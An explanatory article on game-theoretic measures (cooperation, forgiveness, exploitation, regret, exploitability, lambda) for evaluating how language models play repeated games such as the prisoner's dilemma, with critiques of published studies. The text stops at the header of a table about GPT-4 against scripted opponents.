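# Measuring how language models behave in repeated games

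## Repeated games and what a total score leaves out

In a repeated game, the same players play a simple game many times in a row, and after each round they see what the other did. Since the 1950s, economists, biologists and political scientists have used such games to study how cooperation can arise without a binding agreement. In recent years, researchers have had large language models, the text-producing programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, play these games. They record how often a model cooperates, whether it takes advantage of a partner who keeps cooperating, how it responds to a betrayal, and how fast it changes its play. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, give a practical reason for this work: people increasingly rely on these models when making decisions, including ones that affect the welfare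 of others.

Such studies usually also report a total score, which is the number of points a model has collected by the end. The total is easy to compute and to rank models by, but it is a poor guide to how they played, as a few small games can show.

### Three games

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for every combination of actions. In a repeated game, the players play the same game, called the *stage game*, in every round. In the games below, two players choose at the same time, so neither can react to the other's choice until the next round.

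The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play it 100 times in a row in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story, in which a prosecutor tempts each of two prisoners to confess against the other. In the game, each player either cooperates or defects. There are four possible payoffs: T (temptation) for defecting on a cooperator, R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection, and S (sucker) for cooperating with a defector. *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) sets them at 6, 4, 2 and 1, and this section uses the same values.

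| Your points | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | R = 4 | S = 1 |
| You defect | T = 6 | P = 2 |

Any payoffs with T > R > P > S make a prisoner's dilemma. Theorists usually add the condition 2R > T + S, so that two players who cooperate throughout do better than two who take turns exploiting each other. The payoffs here meet that condition, since 2R is 8 and T + S is 7.

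In a single round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Defecting earns 6 points instead of 4 against a cooperator, and 2 instead of 1 against a defector. But two players who both defect get 2 points each, when they could have had 4 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. A player who switches to cooperation while the other defects drops from 2 points to 1. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone goes from 4 points to 6.

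Swapping the 6 and the 4 turns the game into a stag hunt. Two hunters who both go after the stag get 6 points each. A hunter who chooses hare gets 4 if the other goes after the stag and 2 if the other also chooses hare. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 1. Defecting, which here means choosing hare, is no longer the better choice whatever the partner does, and the game has two equilibria, both hunting stag or both hunting hare. Nobody gains by betraying a partner who cooperates, so the problem is now one of trust. Georgousis and colleagues call the hare outcome risk-dominant, roughly the outcome a player would pick when unsure of the partner, but their payoffs don't support this. If the partner is equally likely to do either, stag earns 3.5 points on average and hare earns 3. Stag is the better choice whenever the partner's chance of hunting it is above one third, so a model's choice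 of hare is justified only if its partner seems fairly unlikely to hunt stag.

Players can't gain by cooperating in rock-paper-scissors, because the winner gets 1 point, the loser loses 1, and a tie scores 0. An opponent can beat any fixed choice, so the only equilibrium is for both players to pick each action at random with probability one third. A player who does this averages zero points against any opponent, which is safe but gains nothing against one who always plays rock. A total near zero may therefore come from sound random play or from lucky and unlucky guesses that cancel out.

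### How a model takes its turn

To have a language model play a repeated game, researchers write a prompt that states the rules, the payoffs and some or all of what has happened so far. The model writes an answer, software extracts the move from the text, and the next prompt includes the result. Pal and colleagues label the two options L and R, never mention cooperation or prisoners, report the last round's choices and points, and ask for a single character with no explanation. Georgousis and colleagues supply the full history of actions and payoffs, tell the model to maximise its points, and search its answer for a valid move. Answers that the software cannot read are a separate source of error. The prompt is the model's only record of earlier rounds, so choosing what to include in it is part of designing the experiment.

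### Endings that players know, and endings they do not

When a game is repeated, a strategy is a rule that gives a move for every possible history of play, rather than a single move. Players can punish defection or reward cooperation in later rounds. Whether this sustains cooperation depends a good deal on what they know about when the game will end.

Suppose a game has an *announced horizon* of sixteen rounds, meaning the players know its length in advance. No rounds follow round 16, so the players treat it as a single prisoner's dilemma and both defect. In round 15, they know they will both defect in round 16 whatever they do now, so cooperating has no later benefit and they defect again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call this argument *backward induction*. It predicts 32 points for each player, half of the 64 that steady cooperation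 would have given them.

People do not play like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they behave much the same in long games of fixed length as in games of open length, except in the last few rounds. Critics have a good explanation, which is that the argument requires each player to be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. The players must stay certain even after fourteen rounds of mutual cooperation, which rational players of this kind would never have produced. If one player thinks the other might simply return cooperation for cooperation, it can be sensible to cooperate until shortly before the end.

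In the last round, defecting earns more whatever a player believes about the other player. Pal and colleagues tested five models released in 2024 and 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B) in games that the models knew would last exactly ten rounds. Four of them cooperated in every round of every game. GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game and never before it. Cooperating in the first nine rounds is no sign of poor reasoning, since the models' partners cooperated back, but cooperating in the tenth gives up points. A model that does so may have overlooked the extra points or may give some weight to its partner's points, and its score is the same in both cases.

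The calculation changes when the ending is uncertain. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability p, and a player's partner cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever, a rule called *grim trigger*. John Nash described this rule in comments on Flood and Dresher's report and observed that it is an equilibrium strategy when the game has no fixed end.

Cooperating with such a partner throughout is worth, on average,

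R + pR + p²R + … = R / (1 − p).

Defecting now brings T once and P in every later round:

T + pP / (1 − p).

Cooperation is at least as good when R / (1 − p) ≥ T + pP / (1 − p). Multiplying both sides by (1 − p) gives R ≥ (1 − p)T + pP, and rearranging gives

p ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the payoffs used here, the threshold is (6 − 4) / (6 − 2) = 0.5. When p = 0.5, the game lasts two rounds on average and both plans earn an average of 8 points. Waiting to betray the partner later does not help, because with a constant p the chances of further play are the same in every round. The punishment is also credible, because once both players defect, neither gains by being the only one to stop defecting.

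Cooperation can be stable above the threshold, but it is not guaranteed. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium at any p. A family of results known as the "folk theorem" shows that equilibria of the indefinitely repeated game can sustain almost any share of mutual cooperation. Theory alone therefore does not settle how a competent player should behave, so an experimenter has to observe what the player does.

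### Four rules over sixteen rounds

Four simple strategies appear throughout this research. *Always cooperate* and *always defect* ignore the other player. *Tit-for-tat* cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. *Win-stay-lose-shift* also cooperates first, then repeats its own move if its last payoff was T or R and switches if it was P or S. All four are *memory-one rules*, strategies whose next move depends at most on the previous round.

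With these payoffs, tit-for-tat deters defection less well than grim trigger because it forgives. A partner can defect once, cooperate through one round of punishment, and return to mutual cooperation in the round after. Those two rounds give it 6 + p points on average, compared with 4 + 4p for cooperating in both. Cooperating is therefore at least as good only if p is at least two thirds, whereas against grim trigger p only had to be at least one half.

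The table gives the points that each rule earns over sixteen rounds against three opponents.

| Rule | Against always cooperate | Against always defect | Against tit-for-tat | All three | Without always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 64 | 16 | 64 | 144 | 80 |
| Always defect | 96 | 32 | 36 | 164 | 68 |
| Tit-for-tat | 64 | 31 | 64 | 159 | 95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 64 | 24 | 64 | 152 | 88 |

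Against a permanent defector, tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and defects in the other 15, so it scores 1 + 15 × 2 = 31 and the defector scores 6 + 15 × 2 = 36. Win-stay-lose-shift scores only 8 × 1 + 8 × 2 = 24 against the same opponent, because it counts mutual defection as a loss and so cooperates every other round.

In the tit-for-tat column, three rules score 64. They also make identical moves there, cooperating in all sixteen rounds, so even a cooperation rate doesn't distinguish them. They differ in how they would respond to a defection, but neither player defects in these matches. Rules can also reach equal totals by playing differently. Against win-stay-lose-shift, all four rules score 64, including always defect, which exploits its partner in eight rounds and shares mutual defection in the other eight (8 × 6 + 8 × 2). The partner scores 24 against always defect, compared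 with 64 against each of the cooperative rules.

This problem also arises with real models. In the experiments of Georgousis and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Llama 3.3 70B scored exactly 64 points in every ordinary prisoner's dilemma against another copy of the same model. That score is consistent with both unconditional and conditional cooperation, but the same models' matches against simple programs rule out unconditional cooperation. For instance, they scored about 30 against a program that always defects, which is roughly what a player earns by cooperating twice and then defecting for the rest of the game. A player who always cooperates would have scored 16.

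The totals in the table also depend on which opponents are included. Across all three opponents, always defect has the highest total, with 164 points, but 96 of those come from playing against always cooperate. Without that opponent, tit-for-tat leads with 95 points and always defect comes last with 68, even though every rule behaves as before. A ranking of language models by total score has the same weakness, because it reflects the opponents they played as well as the models themselves.

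### Axelrod's tournaments

The practice of examining a player's traits as well as its score goes back to the political scientist Robert Axelrod. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports a computer tournament for which he invited experts, mostly game theorists, to submit programs. The fourteen entries and a program that moved at random each played all the others, and a copy of themselves, for 200 rounds, with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, scored the most points. The entrants knew the number of rounds, so backward induction implied that every program should defect from the start, yet the eight programs that were never the first to defect took the top eight places.

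Axelrod then published the results and ran the contest again with 62 entrants, who could learn from the first contest. *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980) reports that tit-for-tat won again. This time the players did not know the length of a match. The game had a 0.00346 chance of ending after each move, so the chance of another round was far above the threshold for grim trigger (0.5 with his payoffs too).

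Axelrod drew a list of traits from this. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) gives five. Tit-for-tat is nice (it never defects first), provocable (it retaliates), forgiving (it can return to cooperation), non-envious (it does not try to outscore its partner) and simple enough for others to understand. An observer can check niceness, provocability and forgiveness from the record of moves without looking at the points, and several of the rates that researchers now compute for language models closely resemble them.

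Tit-for-tat defects only in reply to a defection, so it can never finish a match ahead of its opponent. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) rescored the first tournament by counting match wins instead of points. Tit-for-tat had won no matches. The program with the most wins, twelve, had finished eleventh on points, and across the whole field the two rankings were almost uncorrelated (rank correlation −0.10). They also tried a format in which the programs play in three random groups of five and the group winners meet in a final. Over all 756,756 ways of drawing the groups, tit-for-tat won 11% of these tournaments, and the program that had come second in the first tournament won 30%.

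So the most famous result in the field depends in part on the scoring and format, and also on which programs entered. Knight and colleagues got the surviving 1980 program code running again and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs. Another entry, by Otto Borufsen, won 31%, so with different random numbers it might have won the original tournament and become the textbook example. The cooperation rate was unusually high, at 75%, probably because many entrants had read about tit-for-tat's first victory and wrote programs that would cooperate with it. In a larger tournament of 272 programs, most of the leaders were strategies that researchers had trained by machine, some of which did well by exploiting weaker players. Borufsen's program came sixteenth, the best result among the original entries. When the researchers reran the original tournament with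 one move in a hundred flipped at random, Borufsen's program finished tenth and tit-for-tat finished lower.

In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran about 45,600 tournaments, each with a random selection from 195 strategies. They found no strategy that did well across the full range of tournaments. Their revised list of traits keeps niceness and provocability, and adds generosity when moves can be changed by error. They also found that cleverness and a little envy help, contrary to Axelrod's recommendations, and they advise players to adapt to how cooperative the other players are.

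For each program in a tournament, the researchers record its score, its cooperation rate, the number of matches it wins, and how often it cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. In one tournament, two programs ranked next to each other scored 2.875 and 2.874 points per round and cooperated in 70% and 68% of rounds. One of them cooperated 57% of the time after a partner exploited it and 39% of the time after it exploited a partner. The other cooperated 28% of the time after being exploited and never after exploiting a partner.

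## The measures: cooperation, exploitation, adaptivity and others

Most measures of play are simple counts. To see how they work, suppose players A and B play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before (T = 6, R = 4, P = 2, S = 1).

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's move | C | C | C | D | D | C | C | C | C | D | |
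| B's move | C | C | D | D | C | C | C | C | C | C | |
| A's points | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 39 |
| B's points | 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 34 |

Steady cooperation would have given A and B 40 points each. B defects in round 3 while A cooperates, and both defect in round 4. B cooperates again in round 5, but A is still punishing it. Both then cooperate for four rounds. A's moves match tit-for-tat exactly until the last round, when A defects and B can no longer respond.

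### How often a player cooperates

The *cooperation rate* is the share of a player's moves that are cooperative:

cooperation rate = rounds in which the player cooperates / all rounds.

A's cooperation rate is 7/10 and B's is 8/10. The rate doesn't reflect the order of moves, so a player who cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for three would have the same rate as A. It also depends heavily on the opponent. Over sixteen rounds, tit-for-tat's rate is 100% against a copy of itself and 6% against a player that always defects.

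The *joint cooperation rate* is the share of rounds in which both players cooperate, here 6/10. It describes the pair, so it does not show who defected in the other four rounds. A higher rate does not always mean that the players earn more. Two players who take turns exploiting each other have a joint rate of zero and average 3.5 points a round, while two who alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection have a joint rate of 50% but average only 3.

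Some studies measure cooperation separately in the first round, before a player has seen any of its partner's moves. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, call this one-shot cooperation and report it for three small open models, Qwen3 14B, Phi-4 reasoning and Cogito 14B. In tournaments where players met only members of a rival team, Phi-4 cooperated in 13% of all rounds but 29% of first rounds. Because the match could continue, a cooperative first move may also have been an attempt to encourage cooperation in later rounds.

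Players in the study could also leave a match early, so their total scores could not be compared, and the study reported rates instead. Leaving early can also distort a cooperation rate, because a player that leaves defectors spends more of its remaining rounds with cooperators.

*Last-round cooperation* is the share of matches in which a player cooperates in the final round. It is informative only when players are told how long the game will last, and each match gives only one observation. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games and told them the length of each game. In the ten-round cooperation games, which included the prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time overall and 56.9% of the time in round 10. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 56.2% of the time overall, more than 54% of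 the time in round 9, and never in round 10. The overall rates differ by 15 percentage points and do not show this last-round drop.

### Responses to the other player's last move

Three further rates depend on what the other player did in the previous round:

reciprocation rate = share of cooperative moves right after the other cooperated

forgiveness rate = share of cooperative moves right after the other defected

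retaliation rate = 1 − forgiveness rate.

B cooperated in seven of the first nine rounds, and A cooperated after six of those, so A's reciprocation rate is 6/7. A defected after both of B's defections, so its forgiveness rate is 0/2 and its retaliation rate is 2/2. B's reciprocation rate is 5/7 and its forgiveness rate is 2/2. Studies sometimes list retaliation separately, but it is always one minus the forgiveness rate.

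Axelrod called tit-for-tat forgiving, but its forgiveness rate here is zero because it always answers a defection with a defection. Grim trigger's rate is also zero, but the two rules differ after a round in which they defected and the partner cooperated. Tit-for-tat then cooperates again, while grim trigger keeps defecting. A was in that position once, after round 5, and cooperated.

Affonso sorts models into types by their reciprocation and forgiveness rates. Claude Opus 4.6, with rates of 92.8% and 4.5%, is a "strict reciprocator" close to tit-for-tat. Gemini 3 Pro, with 77.5% and 2.8%, is a "grudge-holder" whose play resembles grim trigger. These forgiveness rates are too close to support such different labels, and a rate near zero fits tit-for-tat at least as well as grim trigger. Cooperation rates after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, like those in the tournament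 research, would show which strategy each model's play more closely resembles.

The rates also don't show who started a conflict. B has a perfect forgiveness rate, but both of the defections it "forgave" were A's replies to B's own betrayal, so B was making amends more than forgiving.

Pooling many matches can also make a forgiveness rate misleading. Persistent defectors provide most of the chances to forgive, so a low pooled rate may mainly show that a player stopped cooperating with them. For example, tit-for-two-tats defects only after two defections in a row. If a partner defects once in a match, the rule forgives it, so it forgives in one chance out of one. Over ten rounds against always defect, it forgives once in nine chances. Pooling the chances gives a forgiveness rate of 20%, while averaging the rates of the two matches gives 56%. Affonso pools rounds across opponents, which for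 both of the models above were scripted and included always defect.

### Exploitation

In the prisoner's dilemma, the simplest measure of *exploitation* counts defections on a cooperator:

exploitation rate = rounds in which the player defects and the other cooperates / rounds in which the other cooperates.

A's rate is 2/8 and B's is 1/7. In each of these rounds, the exploiter gets 2 more points than under mutual cooperation and its partner gets 3 fewer. But the count does not distinguish between A's two defections. In round 5, A was punishing B and could not have known that B would cooperate. In round 10, A defected without provocation.

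A stricter version counts only defections that immediately follow mutual cooperation. By that count A and B are equal, each defecting once in six chances. But B defected early enough for A to respond, while A defected too late for B to respond, so researchers need to report the timing as well.

Rock-paper-scissors has no cooperators to exploit. There, exploitation means winning more than zero points a round on average against a predictable opponent.

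### The opponent comprehension round

These measures all describe how a model behaves. Georgousis and colleagues wanted to know how soon a model works out its opponent, so they introduced the *opponent comprehension round*. It is the first round from which a player earns at least as many points as its opponent in 90% of the remaining rounds, including that one. If no round qualifies, the value is higher than the number of rounds in the game.

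A earns at least as much as B in nine of the ten rounds, or exactly 90%. Its comprehension round is therefore 1, the best possible value, even though B exploits it in round 3. B earns less than A in rounds 5 and 10 and doesn't reach 90% from any starting round, so by this measure B never understands A. If A had cooperated in round 10, B's comprehension round would also have been 1, even if B had made the same moves.

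A more serious problem is that, with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, a player can get round 1 without responding to its opponent. A player who defects earns 6 points to the opponent's 1 if the opponent cooperates, and both earn 2 if the opponent also defects. A player who always defects never earns less than its opponent, so it gets round 1 against everyone. Two players who always cooperate also get round 1, because they earn the same number of points in every round.

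In the reported results, two copies of Claude Sonnet 3.7 earned the 64 points that come from steady cooperation. With the plainest prompt, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking earned 32 each, the result of steady defection. Both pairs had a comprehension round of 1.

In rock-paper-scissors, the measure is wrong in the other direction. A player who randomises perfectly loses a third of its rounds on average, so it rarely stays above 90% for long, and its comprehension round in a 24-round game would average about 22. Georgousis and colleagues take high values, such as 21.4 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 against a differently prompted copy of itself, as a sign that models do not easily counter each other's strategies. But two players who randomised perfectly would produce similar values.

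### Regret

The comprehension round compares a player with its opponent, when a test of understanding should compare the player's score with what it could have scored. *Regret* makes that comparison. Blum and Mansour, in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*, define *external regret* as the gap between a player's result and the result of the best single action in hindsight. In terms of points,

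external regret = best total from repeating one action against the opponent's recorded moves − actual total.

B cooperated eight times and defected twice. Always defecting against those moves would have earned A 8 × 6 + 2 × 2 = 52 points, so A's external regret is 52 − 39 = 13. B's is 48 − 34 = 14.

The statistician James Hannan showed in 1957 that a player can bring its average regret per round towards zero in the long run, whatever the opponent does. Computer scientists call a method that achieves this *no-regret*. Blum and Mansour prove that one such method keeps total regret below 2√(n ln k) over n rounds with k actions, if each round's loss lies between 0 and 1. This guarantee is weak in short games. With sixteen rounds, two actions and payoffs that span 5 points, the limit is about 33 points, more than half of what steady cooperation earns.

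In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured regret in GPT-4 and other language models. In many of their tests, including repeated games, regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, as it does for a no-regret method. They also found simple cases in which GPT-4 failed to meet this standard, and they drew no general conclusion about whether language models are no-regret players.

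External regret has a serious flaw in games of cooperation, because it is calculated as if the opponent would have made the same moves whatever the player did. In a sixteen-round match against tit-for-tat, always cooperate scores 64 points. Tit-for-tat cooperates in every round, and defecting against those recorded moves would have earned 96, so the external regret is 32. Always defect scores only 36 but has no regret, because defection is the best reply to the moves tit-for-tat made in that match. Always defect therefore looks better on this measure, even though its own defections caused the punishment that lowered its score.

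*Policy regret* corrects this by asking how the opponent would have reacted:

policy regret = best total from a fixed policy, given the opponent's reactions to it − actual total.

If the only alternatives are constant cooperation and constant defection, always cooperate has no policy regret against tit-for-tat, and always defect has a policy regret of 64 − 36 = 28. Arora, Dinitz and Marinov (2018) prove in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that in some settings any play that does well on one of the two measures must do badly on the other. The conflict disappears if the opponent is itself a suitable type of no-regret algorithm. Tit-for-tat is not such an algorithm, and neither are most of the scripted opponents researchers use.

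Policy regret depends on which alternatives the player is compared with. Arora and colleagues compare the player with one who repeats a single action, whereas *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) allows strategies that change from round to round. The best such strategy against tit-for-tat is to cooperate for fifteen rounds and defect in the last, which earns 66. Compared with that strategy, always cooperate has a regret of 2.

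A record of one match does not show how the opponent would have reacted to other moves. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) handles this problem by assuming that the opponent responds only to the player's last few policies, so its behaviour settles once the player has repeated a policy often enough. Tit-for-tat, for example, settles after one round. A researcher can test other moves by running the script if the opponent is scripted, but has to play new matches if it is another language model.

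### What a measure of adaptivity needs

*Adaptivity* is how far and how fast a player changes its play to suit the opponent or the payoffs. To measure it, researchers need at least two opponents that call for different play, and two benchmarks. The lower benchmark is the best total that a player could reach by repeating one action against all of them. The upper benchmark is the total from the best reply to each opponent. A player's adaptivity is then the share of the gap that it closes:

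share of possible gain = (actual total − best fixed action) / (best replies − best fixed action).

Over sixteen rounds each against always defect and tit-for-tat, constant cooperation earns a total of 80 points and constant defection earns 68. The lower benchmark is the better of these, 80. The best replies earn 32 points against always defect and 66 against tit-for-tat, for a total of 98. The table shows the formula's results for the four familiar rules, along with their comprehension rounds.

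| Rule | Total points | Share of possible gain | Comprehension round against always defect | Comprehension round against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 80 | 0 | never | 1 |
| Always defect | 68 | −0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 95 | 0.83 | 1 | 1 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 88 | 0.44 | 16 | 1 |

Always defect and tit-for-tat both get perfect scores in the comprehension round, but they are at opposite ends on the share of possible gain, because only tit-for-tat adapts its moves to each opponent. A player who isn't told which opponent it faces can't quite reach a share of 1, because it loses at least one point finding out. It can earn 97 at most, a share of 0.94.

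The choice of opponents matters. In the prisoner's dilemma, always defecting is the best reply to any program that ignores its partner's moves, such as one that alternates between cooperation and defection. If all the opponents are like this, the two benchmarks are equal and the model has nothing to adapt to.

The share does not measure how quickly the player adapts. A researcher could measure this by adapting the comprehension round to find the first round from which the player makes the best available move in 90% of the remaining rounds. The best available move depends on the earlier moves, since a player who has just provoked tit-for-tat faces a different problem from one who has not.

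### Exploitability and distance from equilibrium

Exploitation is what a player gains from others. *Exploitability* is what the best possible opponent could gain from it. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, where the players' points add up to zero and a sound player averages zero,

exploitability = the best opponent's average points per round against the player's strategy.

Suppose a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and ties the rest, so it gains 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points a round, or 6 points over 24 rounds. Always playing rock would gain nothing against this player, and always playing scissors would lose 0.25 points a round. The player's exploitability is therefore 0.25, the most an opponent can gain per round. The player's actual score may not show this weakness, because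 it still averages zero against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often.

Estimating exploitability from overall frequencies can give a value that is too low or too high. A player who cycles through rock, paper and scissors in order uses each a third of the time, so its estimated exploitability is zero, but an opponent who spots the cycle wins every round. In a short match, the estimate can be too high because chance produces uneven counts. Over 24 rounds, the estimate for a perfectly random player is about 0.17 on average, not far below the 0.25 of the player who favours rock.

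In the prisoner's dilemma, one player's gain does not equal the other's loss, so it helps to report both. Over sixteen rounds, the best opponent against always cooperate scores 32 points more than it would under mutual cooperation, and always cooperate scores 48 fewer. The best opponent against tit-for-tat defects only in the last round, scoring 2 points more, and tit-for-tat scores 3 fewer.

*Distance from equilibrium* compares the player's choice frequencies with those of an equilibrium strategy. One common version adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of frequencies and halves the sum. For the player above, it is (1/6 + 1/12 + 1/12) / 2 = 1/6. Strategies at the same distance can lose different amounts to an opponent who exploits them. Playing rock half the time, paper a third and scissors a sixth also gives a distance of 1/6, but its exploitability is 1/3. Swapping the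 shares of paper and scissors leaves the distance unchanged and halves the exploitability to 1/6.

The measure also depends on choosing the right equilibrium. A repeated prisoner's dilemma without a known end has many equilibria, and a player who cooperates steadily is far from one but may match another exactly. Researchers can choose the wrong equilibrium even in a game with a clearer target. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, corrected the first release of their study, which had compared models' bluffing with a supposed equilibrium rate of 0.340. When they analysed the game as the models had played it, they found that the strategy behind that rate had an exploitability of about 1.05 points a round, whereas an equilibrium strategy in such a game has an exploitability of zero.

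### The quantal response parameter lambda

A Nash equilibrium assumes that players never make mistakes. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, proposed a model in which they do, though costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. Players choose better actions more often without always choosing the best, and each expects the others to behave in the same way. In the usual version, called logit, a player cooperates with probability

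p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ × d)),

where exp is the exponential function and d is the expected payoff from cooperating minus the expected payoff from defecting. The parameter λ (lambda) measures how sharply the player responds to payoffs. At λ = 0, the player tosses a coin, and as λ grows it chooses the better action almost every time. Researchers fit λ by finding the value that makes the observed moves most likely.

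In a single prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here, cooperating earns 2 points less than defecting if the other player cooperates and 1 point less if the other defects. If the other cooperates with probability p, then d = −(1 + p). With λ = 1, the solution is p ≈ 0.23, so each player cooperates in about 23% of games. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, analyze a similar game with larger payoffs, where predicted cooperation is about 15% at λ = 0.4 and close to zero at λ = 4.

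Multiplying every payoff by ten leaves the game strategically the same but makes d ten times as large. With λ = 1, the model then predicts about one cooperative move in 22,000. To predict 23% again, λ has to fall to 0.1. λ appears in the formula only as a multiplier of payoffs, so its unit is "per point". For identical behaviour, a study that counts cents will therefore report a λ one hundredth as large as a study that counts dollars. Adding a constant to every payoff has no effect, because the constant cancels out of d.

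Pechon-Elkins and Chun therefore also report λ multiplied by the average payoff gap between a player's best and worst options, which removes the units. They also point out that language models choose each piece of text with a formula of the same form, in which a setting called temperature controls the randomness, so a fitted λ reflects both the temperature and the model's response to payoffs.

The formula has a more basic problem in repeated games. Cooperation always earns less than defection in a single round, so if d includes only that round's payoffs, the formula can never predict a cooperation rate above one half. A cooperated in seven rounds out of ten, so its best-fitting λ is 0, the value for a player who tosses a coin. But A was hardly choosing at random, since it followed tit-for-tat for nine rounds and then defected in the tenth for the extra points.

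Researchers can add the value of future cooperation to d, but λ then depends on how they do it. Pechon-Elkins and Chun assume that each player starts by expecting cooperation half the time, moves that expectation 30% of the way towards the other's latest move, and gives some weight to later rounds. Their fitted λ was still zero or close to it for GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 Flash, although about 90% of valid answers in the study were cooperative. Pechon-Elkins and Chun treat λ as a summary of the data, not a measure of rationality, which seems right.

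Economists have also disputed how much the theory can explain. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, showed that it can fit any behaviour in any game of this kind, even under strong restrictions on the random errors. Goeree and colleagues reply that researchers normally assume independent errors with the same distribution for every action, and that this assumption rules out some behaviour, including cooperation rates above one half in a prisoner's dilemma played once. They also see no general reason to expect a λ from one experiment to predict behaviour in another with different subjects and payments.

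### Points per token and invalid moves

Language models read and write text in short pieces called tokens, and longer answers cost more. Georgousis and colleagues measure efficiency as

efficiency = points / tokens × 1,000.

A player who earns 64 points with 2,000 tokens has an efficiency of 32 points per 1,000 tokens, while one who earns half as many points with 500 tokens has an efficiency of 64. Efficiency alone therefore favours quick, poor play. It also breaks down when scores are negative, as they often are in rock-paper-scissors. A player who loses 6 points with 1,000 tokens has an efficiency of −6, while one who loses 6 points with 6,000 tokens gets a better score of −1, despite using six times as many tokens for the same result. Reporting points and tokens separately avoids both problems.

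The *share of invalid moves* is the proportion of answers that contain no legal move or that the software cannot read. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma of Georgousis and colleagues, it was below 1% for every model. When the share is higher, the results can depend heavily on how the software handles these answers. It may ask again, drop the round or fill in a move, known as a *parser default*. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma of Pechon-Elkins and Chun, the software recorded empty answers as defection, which happened in 78% of the moves of one model, Kimi K2 Thinking.

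A few such defaults can change every measure. Suppose A's answers in rounds 4 and 5 were empty and the software recorded them as defections. If we count only valid moves, A's cooperation rate rises from 7/10 to 7/8 and its exploitation rate falls from 2/8 to 1/7. Its forgiveness rate changes from zero to unknown, because A never gave a readable answer after a defection. B's forgiveness rate is also in doubt, because the two defections B forgave were moves A never made.

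## Play against scripted opponents

When two language models play each other, it is often hard to tell whether a defection was a mistake, a punishment or a reasonable guess about the partner. Researchers remove much of this doubt by replacing one of the players with a *scripted opponent*, a program that follows a fixed rule. Because they know the rule, they can work out the best reply and count the points a model loses by departing from it. Against a program that always defects, each cooperative move earns P − S fewer points than defecting would, so a model that cooperates in three rounds out of ten loses 3(P − S) points. Affonso adds that scripts also give every model the same opponent, so differences between models can't come from opponents that adapt differently.

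The model does not know the opponent's rule and usually loses a few points working it out. Failing to play the best reply is therefore a clear weakness only if the model keeps doing so after the opponent's moves have made the rule obvious.

### GPT-4's response to a single defection

*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early study of this kind. The first version tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the version published in 2025 adds Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the results don't show how current models behave.

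The models first played each other in 1,224 matches of ten rounds. The games came from six families, all with two players and two options. In win–win games, for example, the same outcome is best for both players, while in "biased" games both want to choose the same option but disagree about which. Each model's score was the percentage of the maximum possible points that it earned. GPT-4 had the highest average, 85%, and ranged from 99% in win–win games to 76% in "second-best" games, where the players do well to compromise. It scored 87% in the prisoner's dilemma family. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a player can get a full score only by exploiting its partner, defecting in every round while the partner keeps cooperating.

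The researchers then added three scripted opponents in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with T = 10, R = 8, P = 5 and S = 0. The models knew the number of rounds. One script always cooperates, one always defects, and the third defects in the first round and cooperates in the other nine. None of them responds to the other player's moves, so the best reply to each is to defect in every round.

| Script | GPT-4's moves | GPT-4's points | Best reply's points |
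|---|---|---|---|
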